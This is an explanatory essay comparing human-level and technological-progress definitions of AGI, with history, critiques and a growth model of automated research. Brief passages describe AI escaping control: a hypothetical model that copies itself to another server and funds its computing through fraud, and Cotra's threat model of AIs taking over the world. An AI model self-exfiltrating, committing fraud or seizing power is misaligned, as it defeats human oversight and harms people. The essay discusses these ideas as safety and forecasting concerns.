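# Defining AGI by unbounded technological progress or by human-level performance

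## Two meanings of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad competence, unlike a program that does one thing, such as play chess. People use the term for two different thresholds. Under the more common definition, an AI reaches AGI when it matches people across a wide range of mental work. Under the other, AI reaches AGI when it can advance technology by itself, so that the pace of invention no longer depends on how many people work on it or how quickly they think. In principle, an AI could meet either definition without meeting the other, so an announcement, forecast or law about AGI is hard to interpret without knowing which definition its author meant.

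People who use the term AGI often do not say which meaning they intend. In September 2026, OpenAI released an AI model, GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reported that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this answer to mean that AGI is now a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said the same month that AGI had arrived. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) noted that neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold.

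### From narrow AI to human level

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security, for systems that could replace human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation. AI researchers took no notice, according to *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, a compilation of definitions from 1947 onwards. The phrase caught on only after 2002, when the researcher Ben Goertzel needed a book title and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested it. Goertzel wanted to distinguish his subject from "narrow AI", meaning programs that do only one thing, such as play chess or diagnose diseases. He emphasized that an AGI would learn to solve problems it knew nothing about when it was created.

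In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term "AGI" to frustration with projects like Deep Blue, the chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov. Some researchers thought the field had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers the term as a pejorative for everybody else's research.

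Human-level performance was not essential to the idea of AGI. Goertzel calls it "an arbitrary point" in an interview with Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article. The article treats generality and level of skill as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate, but people could ask them about nearly anything. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, concludes that AGI came with those early models. His position is consistent, but most definitions now also require a level of skill. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines it in the common way, as a hypothetical system that matches or exceeds people across the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

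The word "cognitive" was a late addition to definitions of AGI. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky expected machines that would both read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later proposal, the "coffee test", required a robot to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with laundry and doorknobs while computers did advanced mathematics, a mismatch known as Moravec's paradox. Mitchell says that definitions of AGI then lost their connection with the physical world, until the term meant the ability to do whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection.

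In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the field's founding researchers, proposed an "employment test" for human-level AI. It was meant to replace the Turing test, which a machine passes by convincing judges in conversation that it is human. To pass Nilsson's test, an AI would have to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do, and the fraction it could do acceptably would measure progress towards human level. Lecture slides by Nilsson list manual jobs, such as housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, alongside financial examiner and programmer. He later made the criterion the ability to automate the jobs, whether or not anyone actually automates them, partly because many of today's jobs will disappear anyway. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by MIRI, a research institute concerned with advanced AI, adopts the employment test as a working definition. It suggests listing economically important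 jobs and giving the machine a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. MIRI concedes that this is a little unfair to the machine, since no single person could pass a long list of such exams.

The other formulation comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". As Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains, this requires both breadth across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do the work without a person directing each action. The definition is stricter than Nilsson's test in one respect, because a system must outperform humans rather than perform acceptably. It also replaces his sliding scale with a threshold, "most" economically valuable work. OpenAI has since become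 vaguer. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, kept AGI as the company's mission but didn't define it, and according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*, he reportedly called it "a very poorly defined term" a few days before Astra came out.

### What the human-level definition leaves open

The human-level definition of AGI is an AI that matches people, at some stated level of skill, across a broad range of cognitive tasks or jobs. Almost every part of this definition requires a further choice, such as which people to compare the AI with and which tasks or jobs to include.

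Human-level definitions of AGI compare AI with different kinds of people, so a system could meet the least demanding definition and still fall far short of the most demanding. On a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023, the lowest general level is set by unskilled people. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2014 survey of AI experts used a typical person in each profession. METR's working definition requires expert-level performance and the ability to manage complex projects lasting months. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, dislikes the term AGI, but his substitute, "powerful AI", is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

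Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that every choice of tasks for defining AGI expresses a view about what is worth doing. Counting only economically valuable work, as OpenAI does, means treating other work as less valuable. They make a similar point about physical work, which the DeepMind researchers exclude without explanation, although physical tasks seem no harder to test than mental ones. METR also excludes physical work. An AI without a body would fail a good share of the jobs on Nilsson's list.

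How to combine results across tasks may be the choice with the largest consequences. If an AI performs one task twice as well as a person and another a fifth as well, it averages 110 per cent of human performance. It therefore passes a test based on averages but fails one that requires human-level performance on each task. Surveys of AI researchers have used the label "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for two very different standards. Müller and Bostrom defined it as a machine that can carry out *most* professions as well as a typical person. In the surveys that Katja Grace and colleagues began in 2016, it means that unaided machines can do *every* task better and more cheaply than human workers. HLMI has the second meaning from here on. Under that definition, one task that machines are slow to master is enough to delay the date of HLMI.

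### The progress definition

Under the progress definition, AGI is an AI, or a population of AIs, that can keep advancing technology without human contributions. Some writers propose a threshold of this kind outright, while others describe the same event under a different name. In *Built for broad benefit*, a statement of OpenAI's plans, chief executive Altman and chief scientist Pachocki (2026) expect AI doing AI research to become the determining factor in the pace of progress within a few years. Yet they list "an automated AI researcher" and "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as separate goals, so they use "AGI" for the AI that each person would have rather than the AI that would set the pace of progress. Their automated researcher would also not meet the progress definition at first, since they picture it working with human researchers.

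An older, related term is "transformative AI", which Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, described in 2016 as AI that brings about a change at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky intended the term to allow for systems that lack many human abilities. The progress definition also allows for such systems, but it defines AGI by its ability to do research rather than by its effect on society.

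Three separate claims tend to travel together under this heading.

- **Automated.** Research needs no human input. If all the human researchers went home, new results would keep coming.
- **Fast.** Technology advances at some multiple of its historical rate.
- **Self-sustaining.** Growth does not fade, because each advance adds enough research capacity to keep the growth rate from falling.

Strictly, the progress definition requires only that research be automated, not that it speed up. An AI laboratory that worked at the same speed as a human one would satisfy it. Progress can also be fast without being automated, if people still choose the questions while AI does the rest of the work ten times as quickly. Fast thinking doesn't guarantee fast progress either. Amodei expects powerful AI to absorb information and act at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed, but he adds that the response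 time of the physical world may limit it.

Suppose AI takes over all research, and the level of technology (on whatever scale one likes) doubles in the first year, but the growth rate then halves every year, to 50 per cent in the second year, 25 per cent in the third, and so on. Progress in the first years is faster than anything in history, but the level never reaches five times where it started. Had the growth rate held at 100 per cent a year, the level after ten years would be 1,024 times the starting point. Both futures fit the progress definition in their early years, but they lead to very different levels of technology. Anyone who argues from "AI can do research without us" to "technology will explode" therefore needs a separate claim about growth.

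"Unbounded" progress here means progress that is no longer limited by human abilities and human input. The word is unfortunate, because in mathematics an unbounded quantity eventually exceeds any given number. Automated research would still have physical limits, just as a train is free of the limits of human legs but still has a top speed. Research would need energy, chips would take time to make, and cells would take time to grow in culture. Technology might even level off eventually, and its progress would still count as unbounded if physics set that level and people alone could never have reached it. A claim of self-sustaining growth is therefore sensible only for a period of years in which physical limits are still far away.

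### Jagged capabilities

AI systems have jagged capabilities, meaning they are far better than people at some tasks and worse at others. This makes the choice between the definitions matter much more. If AI improved evenly at everything, a system would match expert office workers and expert researchers at about the same time.

The idea is older than today's models. In 2013, MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs of the day that would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. MIRI noted that individual people's abilities are uneven too. But the bundle could not apply what it learned in one domain to another. Language models transfer far more, yet their abilities are still uneven. *agi (disambiguation)*, a short history of the term from jasmi.news, gives the example that AI discovered wholly new proteins before it could count the r's in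 "strawberry".

A recent example is Astra, for which OpenAI reports 98 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests skill at writing software attacks. Astra scored 59.3 per cent on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. Percentages on different tests are not comparable, and without a human score for comparison, 41.4 per cent does not prove that Astra is worse than an office worker. But the results do suggest that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, describes more general gaps in Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He says today's models do not keep learning from experience, lose track of information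 over long tasks, and make basic logical mistakes even though they can solve difficult mathematics.

Two imagined systems show what jaggedness does to the definitions.

One hypothetical system, the office system, handles contracts, payroll, customer complaints, budgets and scheduling as well as an expert would, and completes nearly every office task it is given. In a laboratory it can run any experiment that a scientist describes, but it cannot find a new direction for research. It would very probably count as AGI under METR's definition, and also under OpenAI's Charter if office work of this kind makes up most of the economy's valuable work. It is not HLMI, because finding research directions is a task it cannot do. It is also not AGI by the progress definition, because without scientists it would go on refining known methods until there was little left to refine.

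The research system has the opposite profile. It designs better chips and AI training methods and decides for itself what to try next, but it makes mistakes on a payroll with a few unusual cases and cannot be trusted to deal with customers. On Nilsson's scale it would score close to zero. The progress definition fits it much better, though whether it qualifies is debatable. Chips and AI are only part of technology, and one might also require progress in medicine and materials. People also still run the factories that make the chips. If that labour counts as a "human contribution", no system qualifies until robots can do it, but if only intellectual contributions count, the research system may already qualify.

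The research system might eventually design a successor that can do payroll, in which case crossing the progress threshold would lead to human-level AI after some delay. The office system has no similar way to become a researcher unless people find one. METR allows for a similar order of events when it mentions that systems short of AGI might automate much of AI research and so bring AGI sooner.

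Perhaps neither system could exist. Choosing a good research direction may require the same broad judgement that an office manager uses when things go wrong, in which case the two thresholds would be close together. Or AI research may be unusually easy to automate, because a computer can run and score many of its experiments, in which case the gap could be wide. Definitions cannot settle whether the two thresholds arrive together. If they don't, it also remains open which one matters for which purposes.

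## Arguments for and against each definition

### Where the progress definition comes from

The idea behind the progress definition is older than the phrase "AGI". *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a 1965 paper by the British mathematician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

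Good's definition is an extreme version of the human-level definition, but his argument relies on only one ability, designing machines. A machine that did this better than people would start the same sequence of improvements even if it could not write a sonnet or follow a legal argument. The progress definition requires only that ability. Whether an intelligence explosion follows also depends on how quickly research gets harder, which Good left open.

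The physicist David Deutsch arrived at the idea of unbounded progress through the philosophy of knowledge. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as "universal explainers", who create explanations and who, he argues, can eventually understand anything that can be explained. People can use computers to make up for their brains' limited speed and memory. Deutsch considers an AGI to be a program with the same capacity to create explanations, and he would call it a person. He also thinks this capacity is all or nothing, so performing well at many tasks does not make an AI partly an AGI.

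If Deutsch is right, any mind that truly matched people would share their unlimited reach, and the two definitions would describe the same thing. But he is talking about what people can do in principle, whereas the progress definition requires AIs that can actually keep technology advancing. A five-year-old is a universal explainer on his account but contributes nothing to chip design. *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate about how soon AGI will come, centres the term on a related ability, that of gaining ideas "originarily", which means without copying them. For example, children learn to think about chairs largely by themselves and then attach the word "chair". An idea can be originary even if someone else has already had it.

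In 2021, Karnofsky proposed automated research as a forecasting target. He defined PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", as an AI system or collection of systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He introduced the term partly to avoid arguments about AGI, pointing out that something narrower than general intelligence might automate research, and that this would be enough to make this century extraordinary. Unlike his earlier term, transformative AI, PASTA specifies how he expected AI to affect society.

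Vladimir Nesov, a frequent commenter on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes AI that can complete long tasks and do many jobs from AI that can do research, and he accepts that people might call either one AGI. In a September 2025 comment on Zvi's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he also said that language models were "clearly non-AGI" because they did not keep learning after training, though he thought fixing this probably wouldn't require larger models. This deficiency would matter for both kinds of AI, because an employee who never learns the job or a researcher who can't build on earlier results is not much use.

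### A formal version of "unbounded"

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), by Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind, defines open-endedness mathematically, which offers one way to make "unbounded" precise. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, such as designs, proofs or moves in a game, and an observer tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Here ℓ(t, T) is the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and E is the expected value. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions.

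- **Novelty.** However far ahead the observer looks, something less predictable lies further on. For every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** Seeing more of the sequence makes any given later artifact easier to predict. Whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

A clock is predictable, so it lacks novelty. A stream of random digits is neither novel nor learnable, because later digits are no harder to guess than earlier ones, and studying the earlier ones doesn't help. A field of research is both novel and learnable as long as the next decade's results would baffle today's reader but make sense to someone who had kept up with the journals.

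The progress definition needs more than open-endedness. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, as open-ended because it surprised human players with moves they could learn from, but it only plays go. Human science is also open-ended, so the definition must separately require that people contribute nothing.

The choice of observer is also a problem. If AIs develop technology that no person can understand after any amount of study, the learnability condition fails for every human observer. The AIs then stop counting as open-ended just when they have most exceeded human limits. Another AI could serve as the observer, but people would have to trust its findings.

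### A self-sufficient AI population

In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed a rival milestone, "a completely self-sufficient AI population". This means AIs, along with the chips, power stations and robots they rely on, that could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every person suddenly died. She notes that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had suggested a similar definition of AGI the year before.

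To keep running, the AIs would first have to maintain, repair and eventually replace everything they run on. To multiply, they could at first make their software more efficient, but those gains would run out. They would then need robots to mine quartz pure enough for chipmaking, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and construct the buildings and power plants. As materials or energy sources ran short, they would have to find substitutes. Cotra concludes that they would need to discover new science and go far beyond what people know.

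Cotra's milestone counts the labour of running factories as a human contribution, whereas the progress definition leaves this open. If only intellectual contributions count, an AI that made every discovery by itself while people built its power stations could meet the progress definition, but it would not be self-sufficient. Her milestone doesn't require the AI population to advance quickly. She expects that it would improve itself fast, but she deliberately leaves this out to keep the threshold minimal.

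She chose self-sufficiency because she studies whether AIs could take over the world. AIs that killed everyone before they could maintain their own power supply would also destroy themselves, so they would have to become self-sufficient first. The milestone is less useful to someone interested in medicine, because automated laboratories could produce many new drugs while people still cleaned and repaired the laboratories.

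### The case for the progress definition

Predictions that AI will bring a century's worth of technology within a few years assume that AI will do the research, whether or not it can also manage a payroll. The progress definition therefore picks out the event that these predictions are about. In a 2026 essay on the term "AGI", Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, similarly recommends that anyone who expects a sudden change say which milestone will trigger it and why. Her first example of such a milestone is fully automated AI R&D.

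In her other examples, she associates massive, irrecoverable job loss with AI that is as adaptable as people, and a radical change in how people treat AI with AI that is conscious or otherwise has moral status. The office system imagined earlier could put millions of people out of work without making a single discovery. The progress definition tracks the very large consequences of faster invention, but AI could have other large consequences.

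The definition by unbounded technological progress also needs no list of tasks, because the only abilities that matter are those the research requires. If making better chips requires a new way of polishing silicon, the AI has to find one or find a way round the problem. It needs a sense of humour only if the research requires one.

Uneven capabilities cause less confusion if AGI is defined by unbounded technological progress. An AI that does nine steps of a research project very well but can't do the tenth will get stuck there unless a person steps in, so a high average across the steps can't hide the failure. Someone must still decide how much of technology has to advance for an AI to qualify.

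### Objections to the progress definition

The claim that an AI can *keep* advancing technology is about the future, so nobody could confirm it when it is made. A laboratory without human researchers might publish steadily for a year because it was using up ideas that people had left behind. No finite record can prove that a system meets the two conditions for open-endedness either, because they cover the whole future of a sequence.

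One possible test of whether an AI can originate ideas would be to train it only on what people knew at some past date and see whether it could make later discoveries. Reinvention would count, because the ideas would have to be the AI's own but not new to the world. But the date is hard to choose. If the gap is a few years, the AI might succeed by combining published ideas that no single person had read together. Nearly every human scientist would fail if the gap were eighty years, so an AI's failure would prove little.

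Defenders can reply that people could see the threshold coming even if they couldn't date it. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* grades AIs by how much they multiply the labour that goes into AI research. Near the top of the scale, human help is no longer relevant, and the rough guesses are that AI multiplies labour by more than 30 and the overall speed of AI progress by about 15. Such a scale helps people track progress towards the threshold, but not tell when it has been crossed. Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which AIs do most of the research, people still do a few jobs, and nobody is sure how replaceable those people are.

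Whether a program meets the unbounded-progress definition also depends on chips and institutions. The same program could meet it at a company that lets it order its own experiments and fail at a company where a manager must approve each experiment. This is strange if AGI is supposed to be a kind of mind, since people don't become less intelligent when they lose access to a laboratory. Cotra's milestone has the same property, which she regards as an advantage. She expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own work as soon as AI can do it, and says that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future, which a good forecasting target should bring out. Her reply works for forecasting, but describing the AI itself would require asking what it *could* do with full access to equipment, which is harder to test.

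Few individual people would meet the progress definition. A nurse or a novelist doesn't advance technology, and even a Nobel-winning chemist relies on instrument makers, suppliers and a university, yet all of them clearly have general intelligence. But the definition allows for a population of AIs, so the proper comparison is with humankind, which does meet it. Deutsch could add that each person has the capacity to advance technology, whether or not they use it. Still, the comparison with humankind makes AGI closer to a research community than to a person, and people who want a name for a humanlike mind have good reason to reject this definition. Karnofsky avoided the problem by dropping the term "AGI".

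Thane Ruthenis, another LessWrong commenter, raises the opposite worry, that something *without* general intelligence might qualify as AGI. In his comment on Zvi's post, he gives about a 20 per cent chance to a cluster of outcomes in which language models automate AI R&D of the current kind and so produce an AI capable of wiping out humanity. "But that thing will still not be an AGI," he writes. He compares it to an enormous lookup table that lists the right action for every possible sequence of observations. Given unlimited computing power, the table would behave exactly like a general intelligence, but it would not be built like one, and with less computing power the imitation would quickly get worse. He thinks language models approximate intelligence in this way, by accumulating expertise one field at a time.

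Ruthenis based his low opinion of the models partly on using o3 and Opus 4.1, which newer models have long since replaced. His argument about structure doesn't depend on those models, but it assumes that intelligence is defined by what goes on inside a system. Both definitions of AGI go by what a system can do, so a good enough lookup table would count as human-level too. Ruthenis says that policy should be largely the same whether or not such an AI is a "real" general intelligence.

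A more practical problem is that the automated researchers he imagines in his comment could speed up existing methods but not switch to a fundamentally different design. If those methods reached their limits, progress would stop. Reed (2026) argues similarly in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. Automated AI R&D is therefore weaker evidence of AGI under the progress definition than it first appears, because that definition is about technology in general and requires that progress not depend on people for new directions.

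Finally, AI could do serious harm long before it can advance technology by itself. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AGI is Here* describes a model that copies itself to another server and earns enough through fraud to pay for its own computing. The model would not need to make any scientific discoveries to do this. Cotra thinks AIs could effectively take over the world while still depending on people for physical work, and she warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. Defenders of the progress definition can reply that no single threshold should have to serve every purpose, and that dangerous abilities need their own warning thresholds. This is a fair answer, but it means that AGI in this sense is a poor choice for the only warning threshold.

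### The human-level definition

Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, grants that any threshold for AGI is somewhat arbitrary but thinks human level is a natural one. People are the one known example of general intelligence. Employers and universities have also designed jobs and exams around what people can do, so a machine that matches people could fill existing roles without anyone having to redesign them.

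A bigger advantage is that human-level tests already exist. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) adapts human tests based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, an extensively tested map of human mental abilities, for AI. It compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across ten domains, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 57 per cent. The tests are open to dispute, but they produce scores, and the progress definition has nothing comparable.

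Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* objects that there is no single human level because people's abilities vary too much in any kind of mental work. A definition can deal with this by naming the comparison group. *Clarifying and predicting AGI* also adds a time limit, calling a system a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time t for each. A one-second AGI would have to beat them at quick trivia questions and recognising objects in pictures, and a one-minute AGI at answering questions about a short text. This turns the definition into a scale, so anyone using it has to specify t.

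The choice of tasks is harder to deal with, especially when the person making the claim also chooses them. *AGI is Here* declared in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 amounted to "minimum viable AGI". Its author used the definition he would probably have given in 2018, that an AGI can think, plan, achieve goals and make a meaningful attempt at most tasks a person can do. Two readers also judged the models of the day against human ability but came to the opposite conclusion. One replied that he couldn't get a model to extract and reformat sections of books. The other held that an AI is narrow if there is even one computer task that a typical person can do and it can't.

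Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, criticizes the argument that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. That conclusion can follow if AI only has to beat the adult on a chosen set of tasks. But *A Definition of AGI* requires AI to match the adult in every domain, and the systems of 2024 and 2025 didn't, because they had severe weaknesses in storing long-term memories. The phrase "well-educated adult" makes the argument seem to meet this stricter standard when it meets only the easier one. The remedy is to have the tasks chosen before anyone knows the results, preferably by someone who gains nothing from the verdict.

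OpenAI's version defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, but economic value isn't a mental ability. As Aguilera Briones points out, a machine can displace a worker because it is cheap, without matching the worker's mind, and it can match people at things nobody pays for. Even careful readers disagree about when a system meets this definition. The writer Dean Ball claimed that Claude Opus 4.5 did, or came close, and Cotra answered that it still couldn't do some useful things people do, such as managing a profitable vending machine.

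The philosopher Shannon Vallor would give up the concept of AGI. According to *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025), she compares it to phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning materials released. Scientists now divide intelligence into capabilities that can occur in different combinations, so in her view researchers should study the capabilities that interest them. A defender of the human-level definition can agree with nearly all of this. Asking whether a machine can do an accountant's job doesn't require a theory of general intelligence, and a test with ten separate domains already treats abilities as distinct. Vallor's argument does undermine reporting one overall score.

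In a LessWrong note, Simon Möller objects that "human-level" suggests a system that resembles a human. He argues that because AI's abilities are uneven, by the time the weakest reach human level, the strongest will be far above it and the system as a whole will be superhuman.

An AI that matched human experts at *every* cognitive task would match researchers at research, so enough copies of it could replace the world's research staff. The strictest human-level definition therefore implies the progress definition, at least where only intellectual contributions count. Looser human-level definitions, which require matching humans on most tasks or on average, don't imply it. An AI could meet a loose human-level definition first, then the progress definition, and the strictest human-level definition last.

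### Whether the difference matters in practice

Steve Newman, who co-created the program that became Google Docs, thinks the useful definitions of AGI coincide. He defines AGI as an AI that could cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 per cent of economic activity. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* he writes that seriously world-changing effects, good and bad, might start to emerge at roughly that point. If doing nearly all paid work and doing research without people require much the same abilities, an AI that could do one could soon do the other.

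The commenter who described the self-funding rogue model gives a reason for expecting this. He lists that model alongside an AI that could replace a junior office worker, one that could replace a junior AI researcher, and a group of AIs as hard to defeat as a criminal organisation. He suspects they will all arrive fairly close together because they all still need long-range planning and continual learning. Time-limited comparisons also support this expectation. The longer human experts get for each task, the more the tasks look like research programmes, and *A breakdown of AI capability levels* associates the level at which human help stops mattering with tasks longer than a year. However, its author isn't confident that task length will be the key variable.

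Toner doubts that AI will meet the definitions at the same time, because its jagged capabilities make large gaps between them likely. She compares AGI to a cloud, which looks like a single object from far away but is spread over a wide area up close. AI is now inside the cloud, and serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others still expect it to take a decade or more.

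Toner is clearly right about the looser definitions of AGI, since some people who use them think AI has already met them. This is weaker evidence against Newman, who sets a very high threshold. AI could still meet the demanding definitions at about the same time if one or two missing abilities are holding it back in both office work and research, unless it acquires those abilities much sooner in fields where a computer can check the answers.

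In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the search for a threshold. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear explosion, which was unmistakable to those present and had immediate strategic consequences. They see no AI capability that would have such sudden effects. Companies first have to build products around a capability, and then people and organisations have to change how they work, which can take decades. An announcement of AGI would therefore give businesses and governments nothing to act on. If one defines AGI by its effects instead, people will recognise it only in retrospect.

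This argument is strong against the human-level definition, because an AI office worker changes little until offices reorganise around it. It is weaker against AI R&D automation, where the company that builds the AI is also its first user. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, since it faces little regulation and is already trying to automate itself. The argument is stronger again outside AI, because a new drug still needs clinical trials and a new battery still needs a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept rapid progress in AI itself and still expect other technology to change slowly.

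### Which definition makes the better public standard

Aguilera Briones proposes criteria for definitions that have to settle public disputes, such as whether a contract or regulation now applies. Each definition gets a mark of low, partial or high on each of five questions, with no total, because a total would hide where the definitions differ. The first three columns below give Aguilera Briones's marks for three kinds of human-level definition. The last column applies the same rules to the progress definition, which Aguilera Briones does not score, so those marks are more open to dispute.

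| Question | Human level on chosen tasks | Human level in OpenAI's Charter | Human level on psychological tests | Progress definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a test whose result competent people would accept? | Partial | Partial | High | Partial |
| Does the definition require breadth? | Low | Partial | High | High, if "technology" means more than AI |
| Is it explicit about autonomy? | Low | Partial | Partial | High |
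| Is the standard of comparison precise? | Low | Partial | High | Partial |
| Does it keep the same meaning over time? | Low | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The progress definition is strongest on autonomy, because it clearly excludes an AI that works only when people direct it. It also requires breadth, since nobody can prepare an AI for discoveries that nobody has made. It is only partly testable, because an AI would fail if progress stalled when the people left, but hardly anyone would run the experiment. The definition also doesn't specify how long progress must continue or how much of technology it must cover. A human-level definition with a fixed set of psychological tests is easier to test and more specific, while one that lets the claimant pick the tasks is worse than the progress definition on nearly every criterion.

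Aguilera Briones proposes auditing a definition by asking who wrote it, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it, who can check it and who may change it. The progress definition has a serious problem here, because most of the evidence that AI research no longer needs people would be inside the AI companies, which would have an interest in the answer. Human-level performance is easier for outsiders to check, since they can give a psychological test to any AI model they can use.

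The marks warrant some caution because Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and scored them alone, and describes independent scoring as still necessary. The marks also apply only to settling disputes, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that other purposes would change the weighting. A forecaster needs a definition connected to measurable trends. Someone who wants early protection against dangerous AI should accept some false alarms, which favours thresholds that AI will cross before it can do research without people.

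## What growth models say about progress at AI speed

Whether I. J. Good's intelligence explosion would happen depends on how quickly research gets harder. If research gets harder fast enough, machines could do all of it and still make slower and slower progress. Economists use a standard model to compare this effect with the gain from extra research effort. The model shows when automated research would also be fast, and when it would be self-sustaining.

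### The growth equation

The model goes back to a 1995 paper by the economist Charles Jones, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. It relates the growth rate of technology, g, to the level of technology, A, and the amount of research effort, S:

g = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

The constant α only sets the scale. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would produce twice the growth rate. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so economists usually assume a lower λ. At λ = 0.7, doubling the effort raises the growth rate by 62 per cent. The exponent β determines how quickly research gets harder as technology advances. At β = 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once technology is twice as advanced.

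If people do the research and their number grows at a steady rate n, the growth rate of technology settles at λn/β. Growth above this rate slows down because research gets harder faster than new researchers can make up for, and growth below it speeds up because the extra researchers more than make up for the difficulty. With λ = 0.7, β = 1 and 3 per cent more researchers every year, technology grows by 2.1 per cent a year. The supply of people limits the pace of human technology in the sense that growth would fade towards zero if the number of researchers stopped rising.

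There is good evidence that research gets harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which found that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They add that studies of software and AI algorithms, including one from the research organisation Forethought, find no sign that a fixed human workforce could keep growth accelerating. If AI research is to accelerate by itself, AI has to supply the extra effort.

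### When AI does the research

In AI research, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a given amount of computing power ("compute") can achieve. Suppose AIs have replaced the human researchers at a company with a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting this into the growth equation makes g proportional to A^(λ−β). Better algorithms therefore speed up growth by enlarging the AI workforce, but also slow it because the remaining problems are harder.

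Which effect is stronger depends on the ratio r = λ/β. Growth speeds up if r is above 1, stays constant if r is exactly 1, and slows down if r is below 1. Progress is therefore self-sustaining if r is at least 1.

If β = 1 and r = 1.2, each doubling of A takes 13 per cent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes about ten and a half months and the third about nine, and infinitely many doublings fit into less than eight years. This example is a little optimistic, because it requires λ = 1.2, meaning that doubling the research effort more than doubles growth. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.58, r is still 1.2, but each doubling takes only 8 per cent less time, and the whole sequence takes about thirteen years.

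If β = 1 and r = 0.7, and automation suddenly multiplies research effort by a hundred, growth jumps to about 25 times its old rate, since 100^0.7 is about 25. After that, each doubling takes 23 per cent longer than the last. If A used to double every year, the first doubling after automation takes about 16 days, and the first ten take 16 months instead of ten years. But the faster growth is not self-sustaining. It falls back to the old rate after about four and a half years and continues to fall.

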